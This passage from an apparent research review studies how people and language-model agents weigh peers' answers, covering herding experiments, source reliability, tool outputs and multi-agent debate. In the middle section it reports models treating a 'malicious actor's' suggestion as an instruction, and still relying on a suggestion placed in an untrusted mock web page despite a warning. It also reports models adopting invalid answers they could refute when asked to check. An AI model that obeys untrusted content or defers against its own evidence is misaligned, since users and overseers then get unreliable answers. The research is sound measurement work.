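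A more direct test would change only what the peers could see. In the ten-agent example, the prompt could state either that the nine peers answered separately or that each had read all the earlier answers. With a private signal for B that is right 70% of the time, the correct confidence in A is 99.9% in the first case and 70% in the second. A level-1 agent would report 30% in both cases and a level-2 agent 99.9%, while an agent that reasons about what its peers knew would report lower confidence in the second case.

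## Testing whether agents follow when following pays

Fitting any of these models requires assuming something about what the agent believes. A researcher can instead leave beliefs out and check whether people followed others when following would have paid. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, did this with data from 13 cascade experiments, in which players guess in turn after seeing a private signal and the earlier guesses.

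### From decisions to a curve

Weizsäcker groups decisions by situation. Two players are in the same situation if they played the same version of the game, saw the same earlier guesses and had the same signal. Suppose 40 players saw two guesses of A and had a signal for B. Suppose also that A was correct for 26 of them, so contradicting the signal would have won 65% of the time, and that 18 of them, or 45%, guessed A. This situation becomes one point on a graph, at 0.65 on the horizontal axis and 0.45 on the vertical.

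The horizontal value is the payoff from contradicting one's own signal, where a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. Calculating it requires no theory of how the earlier players reasoned. If odd mistakes made their guesses less informative, the count of correct answers already reflects that.

A perfect player would never contradict their signal when this payoff is below 0.5, and always would when it is above. A player who judges the payoff correctly but chooses noisily, by the logit rule, produces an S-shaped curve. The curve passes through the point (0.5, 0.5) whatever the value of λ, because both options are equally good there. Noise flattens the curve around that point, whereas bias moves the crossing point, the payoff at which people contradict their signal half the time. The last column below shows a player who takes the odds against their own signal to be half what they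 really are:

| Payoff from contradicting own signal | Very noisy (λ = 1.5) | Less noisy (λ = 5) | Biased towards own signal (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 35% | 12% | 4% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 16% |
| 0.60 | 57% | 73% | 33% |
| 0.67 | 62% | 84% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 71% | 95% | 84% |

At a payoff of 0.60, the very noisy player and the biased player both miss many chances to gain by following others. But only the biased player's curve crosses 50% at a payoff other than 0.5. A crossing point above 0.5 means people follow others too rarely, and one below 0.5 means they follow too often.

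In the 13 experiments, the average player contradicted their own signal only when the odds against it were more than about 2:1. With correct beliefs about the other players, odds of 1:1 would have been enough. When following others was the better choice, players did so less than half the time. In an earlier version of his paper, Weizsäcker put their earnings in those situations at 53% of the possible payoff, only slightly more than random guessing would have earned. He therefore rejected rational expectations, the hypothesis that players' beliefs about how others behave are correct on average.

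People did better when the earlier guesses all agreed. In games with symmetric signals, Weizsäcker's curve for those situations is fairly close to an S-shape through (0.5, 0.5). In the rest of the data, when people should have contradicted their own signals, they did so much less often.

### How perfect players can look biased

The payoffs on the horizontal axis are estimates affected by luck. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 situations with 11 independent decisions in each. In 800 situations, the player's signal is wrong a third of the time. In the other 200, where the earlier guesses point strongly against the signal, it is wrong two thirds of the time. The players know this and always make the better choice.

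A signal that is wrong a third of the time has about a 12% chance of being wrong in at least 6 of 11 cases. Around 98 of the 800 situations will therefore seem to reward contradicting the signal. By chance, about 24 of the 200 situations that really do reward it will seem not to, leaving 176. The analyst then sees 274 situations in which contradicting the signal seems to pay, and the players did it in 176 of them, or 64%. In the remaining 726 situations, they seem to choose correctly 97% of the time. The players therefore look reluctant to follow others even though they made no mistakes.

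Because the two groups differ in size, the errors don't cancel. In cascade games, following one's own signal is usually right, so more situations are misclassified by chance in one direction than in the other.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, identified this problem and a remedy. The experimenters chose the signals' accuracy and told the players what it was. An analyst can use that figure instead of estimating accuracy from how often signals happened to be right, and only has to estimate the players' behaviour. When a second player's signal contradicts the first guess, the analyst can calculate the payoff from the known accuracy and a count of how often first players with each signal made that guess.

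To check how much this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players in quantal response equilibrium, who are noisy but have correct beliefs. They then analysed 30,683 real decisions by 2,948 participants, from a set of 13 experiments that shares about 95% of its data with Weizsäcker's. In the table, the figures for people with estimated signal accuracy are Weizsäcker's:

| | Crossing point, accuracy estimated | Crossing point, true accuracy | Right choices where following pays, accuracy estimated | Right choices where following pays, true accuracy |
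|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated players, λ = 1.5 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 47% | 56% |
| Simulated players, λ = 15 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 61% | 88% |
| People | 0.68 | 0.61 | 44% | 60% |

Errors in the estimated accuracy don't seem to explain all of people's bias. The very noisy simulated players have almost the same crossing point as people when the analyst estimates the accuracy, but they would go against their own signal about a third of the time when they should follow it. People did that only 8% of the time, much closer to the 4% for simulated players with λ = 15. For players that consistent, the faulty estimates move the crossing point by only 0.06, about as much as the correction moved it for people (0.07). A crossing point of 0.61 still means that people needed odds of about 1.6:1 against their signal before going against it, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues still reject rational expectations in the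 version published in 2013.

The comment also reports that people earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned when following others paid more, and 93% when following their own signal paid more. The 87% isn't comparable with Weizsäcker's 53%, which must be a share of the full prize, since random guessing wins the prize half the time. If following others wins 65% of the time, random guessing earns 77% of the optimum, and 53% of the prize is 82% of the optimum. Ignoring others therefore seems to have cost people less in both studies than the 53% suggests, and the 87% is less impressive than it sounds because random guessing would already earn much of the optimum.

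### The same people on both sides of 0.5

March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, applied the corrected test to players whose signals varied in accuracy. Some players made public guesses, which were seen by a second group whose own guesses stayed private. The second group's signals were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time, depending on the part of the session.

With signals that were right 67% of the time, these players had a crossing point of 0.55, a mild reluctance to follow others. With the 86% signals, it fell to 0.39. The public guesses never contained more than about two signals' worth of information, so a player's own signal was still the better guide, but players gave in to large majorities anyway. They made the right choice 98% of the time before they saw anyone's guess and 92% afterwards, so they would have done better alone.

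Overweighting one's own evidence by a fixed amount cannot explain both results. A player who counted their own signal twice would have a crossing point of 0.67 with a 67% signal and 0.86 with an 86% signal, but the players' crossing point fell as the signal got stronger. A crossing point measured at one strength of evidence may therefore not hold for stronger or weaker evidence.

An average can also hide opposite errors. When March and Ziegelmeyer classified these players individually, 32% learned from others successfully, 36% followed too often and 31% relied too much on their own signals.

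A further experiment helps explain the reluctance. When players knew that the public guesses came from computers programmed to play rationally, those with weaker signals learned fairly successfully from short runs of guesses. They did worse with human guessers because they wrongly believed that the guessers responded only weakly to their own signals, so their attributed sensitivity, in the terms used earlier, was too low. *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer, 2012) reports a similar effect. Players chose correctly 84% of the time when their peers were computers and 77% when they were people.

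But doubts about other people's choices can't be the only cause. Conlon, Mani and colleagues found in *Not Learning from Others* that people gave less weight to information that someone else had discovered, even when they saw it themselves. In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment*, De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues (2022) found that people weighted their own signal correctly when it confirmed what they had learned from others, but too heavily when it contradicted what they had learned.

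A crossing point above 0.5 can arise without a mistaken belief or a faulty update. March and Ziegelmeyer's players followed others less often when their own guesses would become public. When it paid to contradict their own signal, they did so 55% of the time, compared with 76% for players with equally good signals whose guesses stayed private. March and Ziegelmeyer attribute the difference largely to altruism, because a guess that reveals the player's signal helps those who guess later. An agent in a debate could have the same reason to state its own view before deferring.

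The benchmark also uses information that no player had. March and Ziegelmeyer calculated the payoffs from guesses in every session, including some guesses that never became public. A player who has seen only a few rounds may therefore be discounting others' guesses rationally even if their crossing point is above 0.5.

### Rerunning the same situation with a language model

Human players rarely face exactly the same situation often enough for experimenters to measure their response well. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' curve uses 358 situations with an average of 45 decisions each, made by many different people. An experimenter can give one language-model agent the same prompt hundreds of times, with no memory of earlier runs. If the agent follows its peer about half the time, the standard error of that frequency is 15 percentage points after 11 runs and 2.5 after 400. The experimenter can also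 create as many situations as needed near the expected crossing point and draw a separate curve for each model.

The same can be done with whole groups. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) ran the same model through several parallel "worlds", in which agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each item, and compared the outcomes with choices made independently. Each situation has to include everything about the peers that could affect the choice. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) found that measurements of a single agent could predict how posts spread through a network only if they accounted for how many contacts the agent had.

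The horizontal axis is easy to get right if the experimenter sets the accuracy of every source. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) did this with nine models in medical, legal and investment scenarios. Each model received one private clue and the opinions of one to three advisers, all with the same stated accuracy. When the clue and the advice cancelled out exactly, a noisy but unbiased agent would contradict its clue half the time:

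| Scenario | Accuracy of each source | Models went against their own clue at a tie | Weight on own clue | Weight on each human adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 66.7% | 46% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Legal | 55% | 60% | 0.81 | 1.55 |
| Investment | 70% | 39% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The correct weight is 1 throughout. The models gave advisers too much weight in the legal scenario, which the paper attributes to the greater uncertainty there. But the scenario changed along with the accuracy, so the legal story itself may have caused the overweighting. Each task also ran only three times per model, and the models varied widely at ties. Both choices are equally good at an exact tie, so a model that always breaks ties in favour of its advisers may have no harmful bias. Tests on either side of the tie, at payoffs of 0.45 and 0.55 for example, would show whether the preference persists when one choice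 is better.

With real peers, the experimenter doesn't set their accuracy, so the problem in Ziegelmeyer and colleagues' comment returns. Running the agent 400 times on one question measures precisely how often it follows its peer on that question, but not how often following is right. Rerunning the peer doesn't measure that either, because a peer can give the same wrong answer every time. The experimenter has to estimate the peer's reliability from other questions with known answers, and a peer that gets 14 of 20 right could plausibly have a true reliability from 48% to 85%.

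Suppose an agent is 70% sure of its answers to two-option questions, and correctly keeps them when a peer that is right 65% of the time disagrees. If the peer happens to score 15 out of 20 in the experimenter's sample, the agent will appear to have ignored a peer with 75% accuracy. Such sampling errors will tend to make the agent look stubborn when most peers in the test are weaker than it, and too deferential when most are stronger.

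Asking more questions reduces the error, and so does splitting the sample, which Weizsäcker did to allow for measurement error. In a simple version, the experimenter uses scores on half the questions to pick the peers that seem worth following, then measures their reliability on the other half. A weak peer that scored well by luck on the first half will probably not be as lucky on the second.

Even an exact figure for a peer's average accuracy can mislead an experimenter if the agent knows more about a particular question. Suppose a peer is right on 95% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones, in equal numbers, and the agent is 75% sure of its own answer on both. An agent that can tell easy questions from hard ones should follow the peer only on the easy ones. An experimenter who knows only the peer's 80% average would expect the agent to follow it every time, and would wrongly count the agent's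 refusals on the hard half as mistakes.

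## How language models respond to a peer's reliability

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo and colleagues told two small open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, how often a source was right. The stated accuracy made little difference.

### What a stated accuracy changes

Guo and colleagues took 200 four-option exam questions for each model and chose one option per question to suggest, whether or not it was correct. The prompt said that an independent predictor had chosen this option. It described the predictor as right with a stated probability and otherwise equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. The model then reasoned in writing and answered. The researchers ran each prompt at least 200 times, with and without the prediction, to measure how far the prediction moved that option's log-odds. With four options, the formula given earlier makes the correct shift log(3r/(1−r)),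 where r is the stated accuracy.

The last two columns below convert each model's shift back into the accuracy that would have justified it:

| Stated accuracy | Correct shift | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift | Accuracy that fits Qwen's shift | Accuracy that fits Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 | 71% | 65% |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 | 81% | 60% |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 | 83% | 62% |
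| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 | 86% | 63% |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 | 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 | 95% | 69% |

Between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, the shift towards the predictor's answer should have risen by 5.89. It rose by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. At 25%, where the predictor does no better than random guessing, both models still moved strongly towards its answer. They also did so below 25%, where its answer is evidence against the option it names. Gemma moved slightly further towards a predictor that was never right than towards one that was right 75% of the time.

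At a stated accuracy of 95%, Qwen's peer weight is 0.99 and Gemma's is 0.47. At 50%, they are 2.6 and 1.5. Testing only 95% sources would have made Qwen look well calibrated and Gemma distrustful, while testing only 50% sources would have made both look gullible. Gemma treated every source in the table as if it were right 60% to 69% of the time.

Part of the shortfall at high accuracies comes from the measurement. If a model alone already chooses an option 95% of the time, 200 runs can't measure a shift larger than about 3.1. But when the stated accuracy was 95%, Gemma chose the suggested option in only 75% of runs, while correct updating would have given about 94%, so it could have shifted much further. The limit also can't produce a positive shift at a stated accuracy of 25%.

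When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* a certain option, that option's log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. So the models could use an explicit denial, but they didn't work out that a peer's low accuracy amounts to one.

### Dogs, professors and calculators

In a test with 800 questions per model, Guo and colleagues also replaced the stated accuracy with a description of the source. One version of the prompt said "My dog thinks the answer is" followed by an option. Others credited the suggestion to a friend, a professor or a malicious actor trying to mislead the model.

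| Source | Qwen's shift | Gemma's shift | Accuracy that fits Qwen's shift | Accuracy that fits Gemma's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3.86 | 3.42 | 94% | 91% |
| Dog | 2.40 | 2.08 | 79% | 73% |
| Malicious actor | 0.44 | 0.44 | 34% | 34% |

The friend had nearly the same effect as the dog. A third small model, SmolLM3 3B, also followed the professor most. Giving the dog's opinion a little weight might be reasonable, since a person who mentions it may be hinting at their own, but it's hard to see what would justify treating the dog as right 79% of the time.

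Changing "dog" to "professor" moved Qwen by 1.46, as much as changing "5%" to "95%" did. It moved Gemma by 1.34, more than three times as much as changing the percentages did. In Batra and colleagues' debates, however, a stated track record influenced the models more than a professor's title did. Small models may handle familiar roles better than probabilities.

Warning the model reduced the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0 but still left shifts of 1.0 to 2.1. The researchers put the professor's or dog's suggestion in a mock web page and told the model that the page was untrusted and that it shouldn't rely on the suggested answer.

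Kawada and Kellis found that labels also affected larger models when they tested nine open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on arithmetic. All nine adopted a wrong number more often when it arrived as a tool's output than when a user stated it. When a user stated it, models adopted it more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", by a median of 18 percentage points. Trusting a calculator over a person is sensible in arithmetic, so the preference alone isn't miscalibration. But anyone can type that a calculator produced a number, and the model has no way to check. The preference also depends on the task. In two Llama models, it reversed once the researchers included word problems, systems of equations and logic puzzles.

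In *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, the cascade experiment with nine models described earlier, Zhong and colleagues labelled some advisers human and others AI, with the same stated accuracy for both. The models gave the two kinds of adviser practically identical weights.

### Why a model might follow a useless source

A model may not believe what the prompt says about the source. Qwen's shifts between 5% and 95% roughly match those of an agent that is 84% sure that the stated accuracy is false and the predictor is really right 95% of the time. Qwen's response could be rational if it had good reason for that suspicion. The prompt gives no such reason, although suggested answers to exam questions may usually have been correct in Qwen's training data.

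Some runs suggest a different cause, which is that the model read the suggestion as an order. Qwen once wrote of the malicious actor's suggestion, "It is an instruction to me", and gave the suggested answer. Gemma reasoned similarly in another run. A model that does this isn't estimating the source's reliability, so correcting its beliefs about the source wouldn't help.

The size of the shift also varied a lot from question to question, and mostly in the same way whatever the source. Across questions, the correlation between the dog's influence and the friend's was 0.86 in Qwen and 0.89 in Gemma. Differences in reliability between subjects could well explain such variation for a professor, but not for a dog, so the models apparently shifted more easily toward some answers than others, whoever suggested them.

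Guo and colleagues propose that training could create such a tendency by rewarding models for agreeing with suggestions. To test this, they built a tiny model and trained it to answer 800 artificial four-option questions and to use hints from two sources. One source was uninformative, and the other was right about 47.5% of the time, which justifies a shift of 1. They then rewarded the model equally for choosing the hinted answer from either source, and penalised it for departing from its earlier behaviour.

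In theory, the best response to that reward is to add 1.67 to the log-odds of the hinted answer, whichever source gave the hint. After this training, the model also followed the uninformative source, though it still followed the better one more. Its answers to questions without hints changed too, even though this stage of training included no such questions. The researchers therefore split the final shift into three parts: the shift before training, plus the change in the hinted answer's log-odds when the hint was given, minus the change when it was not.

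This account could explain why Qwen and Gemma followed a predictor that was right 25% of the time, but not why they responded so weakly to the stated accuracy. A reward that adds the same amount for every source leaves the difference between good and bad sources unchanged, so a model that began with the correct gap of 5.89 should have kept it. Guo and colleagues had no access to earlier versions of Qwen and Gemma, and they don't claim that the models were trained this way.

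The three models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters because running larger ones hundreds of times on every question would have cost too much.

### Too little weight on the model's own view

An agent can also follow a peer too readily because it gives too little weight to its own initial view. Suppose it favours its own answer by 9 to 1, and the peer's answer should shift those odds towards the peer by a factor of 6. The agent should still favour its own answer by 1.5 to 1. But if it gives its initial log-odds a weight of only 0.4, its initial odds fall to 2.4 to 1, and it ends up favouring the peer's answer by 2.5 to 1. Someone who compared the agent's confidence before and after would calculate a weight of 1.7 for the peer's evidence, although the agent gave that evidence the correct weight of 1.

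Kawada and Kellis measured how much weight models give their initial view by reading the probabilities each model assigned to possible answers before and after it saw a suggestion. They suggested different wrong numbers for the same problem, some of which the model had initially considered much more likely than others. Under Bayes' rule, that advantage should carry over in full, for a weight of 1. The nine models' weights ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. The weights were lower when the suggestion came as tool output (0.00 to 0.44) than as a user's statement (0.30 to 0.85). The 0.00 was for Gemma 4 E4B, which ignored its initial view completely when shown a tool's answer.

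The models Guo and colleagues tested don't show this fault. A suggestion moved their log-odds by about the same amount whether they initially gave the option a 10% or a 90% chance, which implies a weight between 0.92 and 1.09 on the initial view. These models reasoned at length and chose among four options, whereas Kawada and Kellis read probabilities for an immediate answer to an arithmetic problem. Guo and colleagues also compared different questions rather than different suggestions for one question. Any of these differences could affect the weight, so the range of 0.20 to 0.65 may not apply to agents that reason before answering.

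Even when a model gives its initial view less weight, that view affects which errors it accepts. Kawada and Kellis found each model's most common wrong answer to a problem and compared it with other wrong answers about as far from the truth. Gemma 4 31B accepted its own typical error 65% of the time and the others 6% of the time. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted theirs 99% of the time and the others 63% to 66% of the time. Any system that updates its beliefs would show most of this gap, because an answer that starts out more probable needs less support. But in the models that didn't accept almost everything, the typical error kept an advantage after the researchers allowed for its initial probability. It should get less weight when a similar model suggests it, because a similar model's typical errors are weaker evidence.

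The same wrong suggestion could help or harm, depending on how well the model did by itself. On problems that a model almost never solved, a wrong number close to the truth raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On problems that it solved 76% of the time unaided, the same kind of suggestion cut accuracy to 22%. Eight of the nine models each had a single threshold of unaided accuracy, between 16% and 47%, above which these near misses began to do harm. Some harm from wrong answers is unavoidable, but Kawada and Kellis estimate that Gemma 4 31B fell up to 26 percentage points short of a perfect updater that started from the same beliefs.

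### The latest evidence counts most

In *Steering the Herd*, Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) had EXAONE Deep 32B play a series of buyers, each deciding whether to buy a car after seeing earlier buyers' decisions and a private message about the car's quality. The model reacted too little to messages that agreed with its existing belief and too much to messages that contradicted it. As a result, starting a cascade took a stronger consensus than it would with Bayesian buyers.

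The researchers checked whether the model acted on the beliefs it reported. It nearly always bought when it put the chance of a good car above 50% and declined when it put the chance below 50%. It would also pay about as much for a bet on the car's quality as its stated belief implied.

Too little weight on existing beliefs would produce both errors. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the car is good and gets a message that is right 70% of the time. The right column shows an agent that gives its initial log-odds half their proper weight:

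| Message | Correct belief that the car is good | With half weight on the initial belief |
|---|---|---|
| Car is good | 90% | 82% |
| Car is bad | 63% | 46% |

The agent seems to underreact to good news and overreact to bad news, but it interprets the message correctly in both cases.

In this game, the initial belief comes from other buyers' decisions and the private message arrives afterwards, so favouring the most recent information can look like discounting peers. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, the initial belief is the model's own and the outside answer comes last, so the same tendency can look like deference. Kawada and Kellis tested the effect of order by giving a model two messages in both orders, and the later one counted for more. Putting a peer's answer before the agent's private evidence in half the trials, and after it in the rest, would show whether an apparent bias about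 peers is a bias about order.

### Adopting answers the model can refute

Kawada and Kellis found the most extreme deference on logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions on a set of true-or-false variables, and a solution has to satisfy them all. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked just by going through the list. Twelve models each saw proposed solutions that broke at least one condition, and they adopted 93% to 100% of them.

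In separate runs, the researchers asked the same models whether those proposals were valid and let them work through the answer. Eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the proposals, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. Yet when asked to solve the puzzle, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposals they had rejected in the separate check. Qwen3 32B adopted every invalid proposal, despite rejecting all of them when asked to check.

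The models followed the suggestion almost every time without using their ability to find its fault, so they can't have been discounting their peers. A mistaken belief that the source was very reliable doesn't explain this well either, because one broken condition rules out a proposal, however good the source.

The models may never have checked the proposal while solving the puzzle. The rejections came from separate runs, and most of the solving runs included very little written working. When the researchers allowed up to 4,096 tokens of working on physics and molecular biology problems, ten of the twelve models still used only a few dozen. Gemma 4 31B used more. It adopted wrong answers 93% of the time when it had to answer briefly, but with the higher limit the rate was 45% in its shortest attempts and 21% in its longest. Telling a model to check a peer's answer before using it might therefore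 help more than telling it how reliable the peer is.

Adopting an invalid proposal also leaves a model no worse off if it has no better answer. Ministral 3B solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided, so it would nearly always have been wrong without the proposal. This justification is weaker for models that solved more puzzles. The rejection rates may also overstate how well the models check proposals, because the checking runs that allowed written working contained only invalid proposals, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. When the researchers asked about individual conditions and included valid cases, eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, where guessing gives 50%.

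### General caution is not distrust of peers

An agent that changes its answer too little after seeing a peer's answer may underreact to all evidence. To tell whether it distrusts its peers in particular, an experimenter has to compare its response to them with its response to other evidence of the same strength.

In the cascade experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the private clue and each adviser had the same stated accuracy, so the weights the models gave them can be compared directly. In the medical task, the models underweighted both, at 0.57 for their own clue and 0.66 for each human adviser. Without the figure for their own clue, the 0.66 would have looked like distrust of their peers.

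The method has to let the weights on private and social evidence both fall below 1. Zhong and colleagues adapted their method from *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making* (Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber, 2016), which studied people guessing which of two urns a ball had come from. In the 2016 model, the two weights always add up to 2, so it can show which kind of evidence a person favours but not that they underweight both. Participants in that study favoured their private evidence.

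Zhong and colleagues interpret the weight of 1.55 on advisers in the legal task as something like social pressure, which takes over when the evidence is weak. The paper doesn't say how it coded the evidence, but Schöbel and colleagues used log-odds, and a benchmark of 1 makes sense on that scale. The weights then correspond to these accuracies:

| Task | Stated accuracy of every source | Models treated their own clue as | Models treated each human adviser as |
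|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 66.7% | 60% | 61% |
| Legal | 55% | 54% | 58% |
| Investment | 70% | 67% | 65% |

A weight of 1.55 means treating a 55% adviser as a 58% one. That overestimate of 3 percentage points is smaller than the underestimate of about 5 points for advisers in the other two tasks. The error looks large as a ratio only because a 55% adviser deserves so little weight.

The way the models reported confidence may explain some of it. They had to give a number from 50 to 100 for the option they chose, so when the correct figure is 55, a careless answer has far more room to be too high than too low. An answer that is too high tends to favour the advisers, because they often outnumber the single clue and decide which option the model picks.

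Social pressure remains a possible explanation, because the advisers in the legal task counted for nearly twice as much as an equally accurate clue. But the experiment gave the models no audience to please and no reward for agreeing. A better test would hold the advisers' accuracy fixed and vary something that affects only the pressure to conform. Schöbel and colleagues did this in a second study, a medical version of their task, by changing the rank of an earlier decision-maker. People gave more weight to the higher-ranked colleague, especially when that colleague contradicted their own evidence.

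The models' stated confidence is a check on the coding. When a model's own clue and one adviser agree, the legal weights imply a confidence of 62%, and the models reported an average of 61% at that strength of evidence. The investment weights imply 79%, and the models reported 78%. In the medical task, however, the weights imply 70% and the models reported 77%, close to the correct 80%. The models' general caution in that task may therefore be much milder than the weights of 0.57 and 0.66 suggest. The comparison between the two weights doesn't depend on the coding, and it gives no sign that the models distrusted their advisers.

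### Learning reliability from experience

Outside experiments, an agent usually has to judge a peer by its record. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) showed models a history of interactions with four peers and measured how often they identified the most reliable one. On one set of exam questions, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time. On a harder set, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash scored above 85%, while two small Qwen models scored 40% to 52.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The small models improved steadily with training.

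Identifying the best peer doesn't settle how much weight it deserves. Even the best may be less reliable than the agent itself.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested how seven models use evidence about the reliability of partners that could be wrong. Each model made three decisions in a row about whether to rely on its partner, check its work or help it. Every option had a stated cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. The strongest model came close to it, but others could respond to a partner's record and still choose poorly. They bought too many safeguards, paid for checks that could not change their decision, or passed up chances to learn about the partner in order to save money immediately.

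Current frontier models may also handle stated reliabilities much better than the small models in Guo and colleagues' study, as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did in Shao and colleagues' experiment. But the prompt in that experiment posed an explicit probability problem. A peer's answer in the middle of a legal or coding task doesn't look like a probability problem, so a model that can do the calculation may not do it.

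## Debate: separating peer influence from an agent's own instability

Some answers that change in a debate would have changed anyway, so counting every change as peer influence overstates its effect. Researchers can separate peer influence from the agent's own instability with a no-peer control, a rerun in which they ask the agent to reconsider without showing it any peer's answer.

### Three reruns from the same first answer

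Hao and colleagues built their experiment around this control. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They disagreed on 1,048 questions, and the 1,040 with complete records gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then reconsidered its first answer in three reruns. It saw only its own previous answer in one, its own and its four peers' answers in another, and the peers' answers and reasoning in the third.

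| What the agent saw | Answers that changed | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first answer) | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Own previous answer | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers too | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning too | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

To isolate the peers' effect, Hao and colleagues looked only at the 3,277 pairs in which the agent had kept its answer when rerun without peers. In 960 of them (29.3%), the agent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. In another 487, it kept its own answer after seeing the peers' answers alone but switched to a peer's answer after reading the reasoning.

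The 29.3% probably still includes some noise, because an unstable agent could repeat its answer in the one no-peer rerun and be counted as "stable". The screening did remove many unstable agents. Of the agents that changed their answers alone, 70% also changed after seeing their peers' answers, compared with 33% of those that had not changed alone. If every agent had the same 37% chance of changing its answer in any rerun, the screening would have achieved nothing, since 37% of the "stable" agents would change in a second no-peer rerun. Such a rerun would be needed to find out how many unstable agents remained. Some of these agents would switch to a peer's answer by chance, since the peers were copies of the same model and prone to the same few answers.

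The wording of the control also matters. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider, perhaps because "reconsider" suggests that something is wrong. A control should therefore use the same instruction as the debate, as it did in the main experiment.

Models differ greatly in how stable they are. On questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without seeing its peers' answers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it saw its peers' answers, so if a model seems easily swayed based on a raw count of changed answers, its peers may have steadied it.

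### Corrections and new errors

Of the 960 switches to a peer's answer, 349 corrected an error, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 exchanged one wrong answer for another. The 295 new errors don't show that the agents were too trusting, because an agent that rightly defers to better evidence will still sometimes give up a correct answer. These agents also made 452 new errors, along with 727 corrections, when they reconsidered alone.

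Agents can only copy a correct answer if a peer offers one. Of the 1,811 stable agents that started with a wrong answer, 49% had no peer with the right one, and only 11% faced a majority that had it. Hao and colleagues also took 250 agents with wrong answers and set the four peers' answers. With no correct peer, 5.6% of the agents ended up right, which they can't have achieved by copying. Accuracy was 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

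The natural debates also show how agents responded to support from their peers. The table covers stable agents in cases where someone in the group was right, and uses the rerun that showed only the peers' answers. Net corrections are corrections minus new errors, calculated from the published rates:

| Peers who shared the agent's answer | Agent's first answer was right | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer | Net corrections |
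|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 68% | 60% | 40 |
| 1 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 6 |
| 2 | 59% | 22% | 34% | 5 |
| 3 | 74% | 6% | 19% | 3 |

Agents yielded to their peers more often when fewer peers agreed with them, which is also when the agents were more often wrong. Sensible weighting of peers' answers would produce the same pattern. When three peers agreed with an agent and one disagreed, the agent followed the dissenter 19% of the time when the dissenter was right and 6% when it was wrong. The vote count was the same in both cases, so the agents weren't only counting votes.

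Individual accuracy was higher with full debate than in the no-peer rerun, but the majority vote was right equally often, at 77.35%. Debate corrected the group's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107, while using 57% more tokens. Higher individual accuracy may have failed to improve the vote partly because lone agents made most of the net corrections in the table. When a lone agent joins a correct majority, its own score improves but the group's answer stays the same.

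### Telling agents to resist

Hao and colleagues also tried to prevent harmful switches by telling some agents to change an answer only for a concrete reason, not merely because others disagreed. Using information available before the second round, they predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the instruction to the top 20%.

In that group, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points, corrections by 2.1, and switches between wrong answers by 5.5. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points, with a margin of error from −3.5 to +2.0. If these agents had been following their peers far too readily, telling them to follow less should have noticeably improved their accuracy.

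The same instruction looked much better in a test restricted to agents that had started with the right answer. Among those most likely to abandon it, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 57.1%. But telling agents to stand firm is unlikely to hurt accuracy when they are already right, and outside an experiment nobody knows which agents are right.

### Debate compared with more time alone

Batra and colleagues gave their control agents as many rounds as the debaters, so debate had no advantage from extra attempts. To see when agents changed their minds, they stopped each agent before it had written any reasoning of its own in a round and made it answer immediately. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the changes in debate had already happened by that point, compared with 22% of the changes without peers. The figures were 52% and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 49% and 13% for Gemma 4 E4B.

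An agent without peers mostly changed its answer while writing, whereas peers' answers often influenced it as soon as it read them. This difference in timing helps separate peer influence from noise, but an early change isn't necessarily careless, because the model may have assessed the arguments as it read them.

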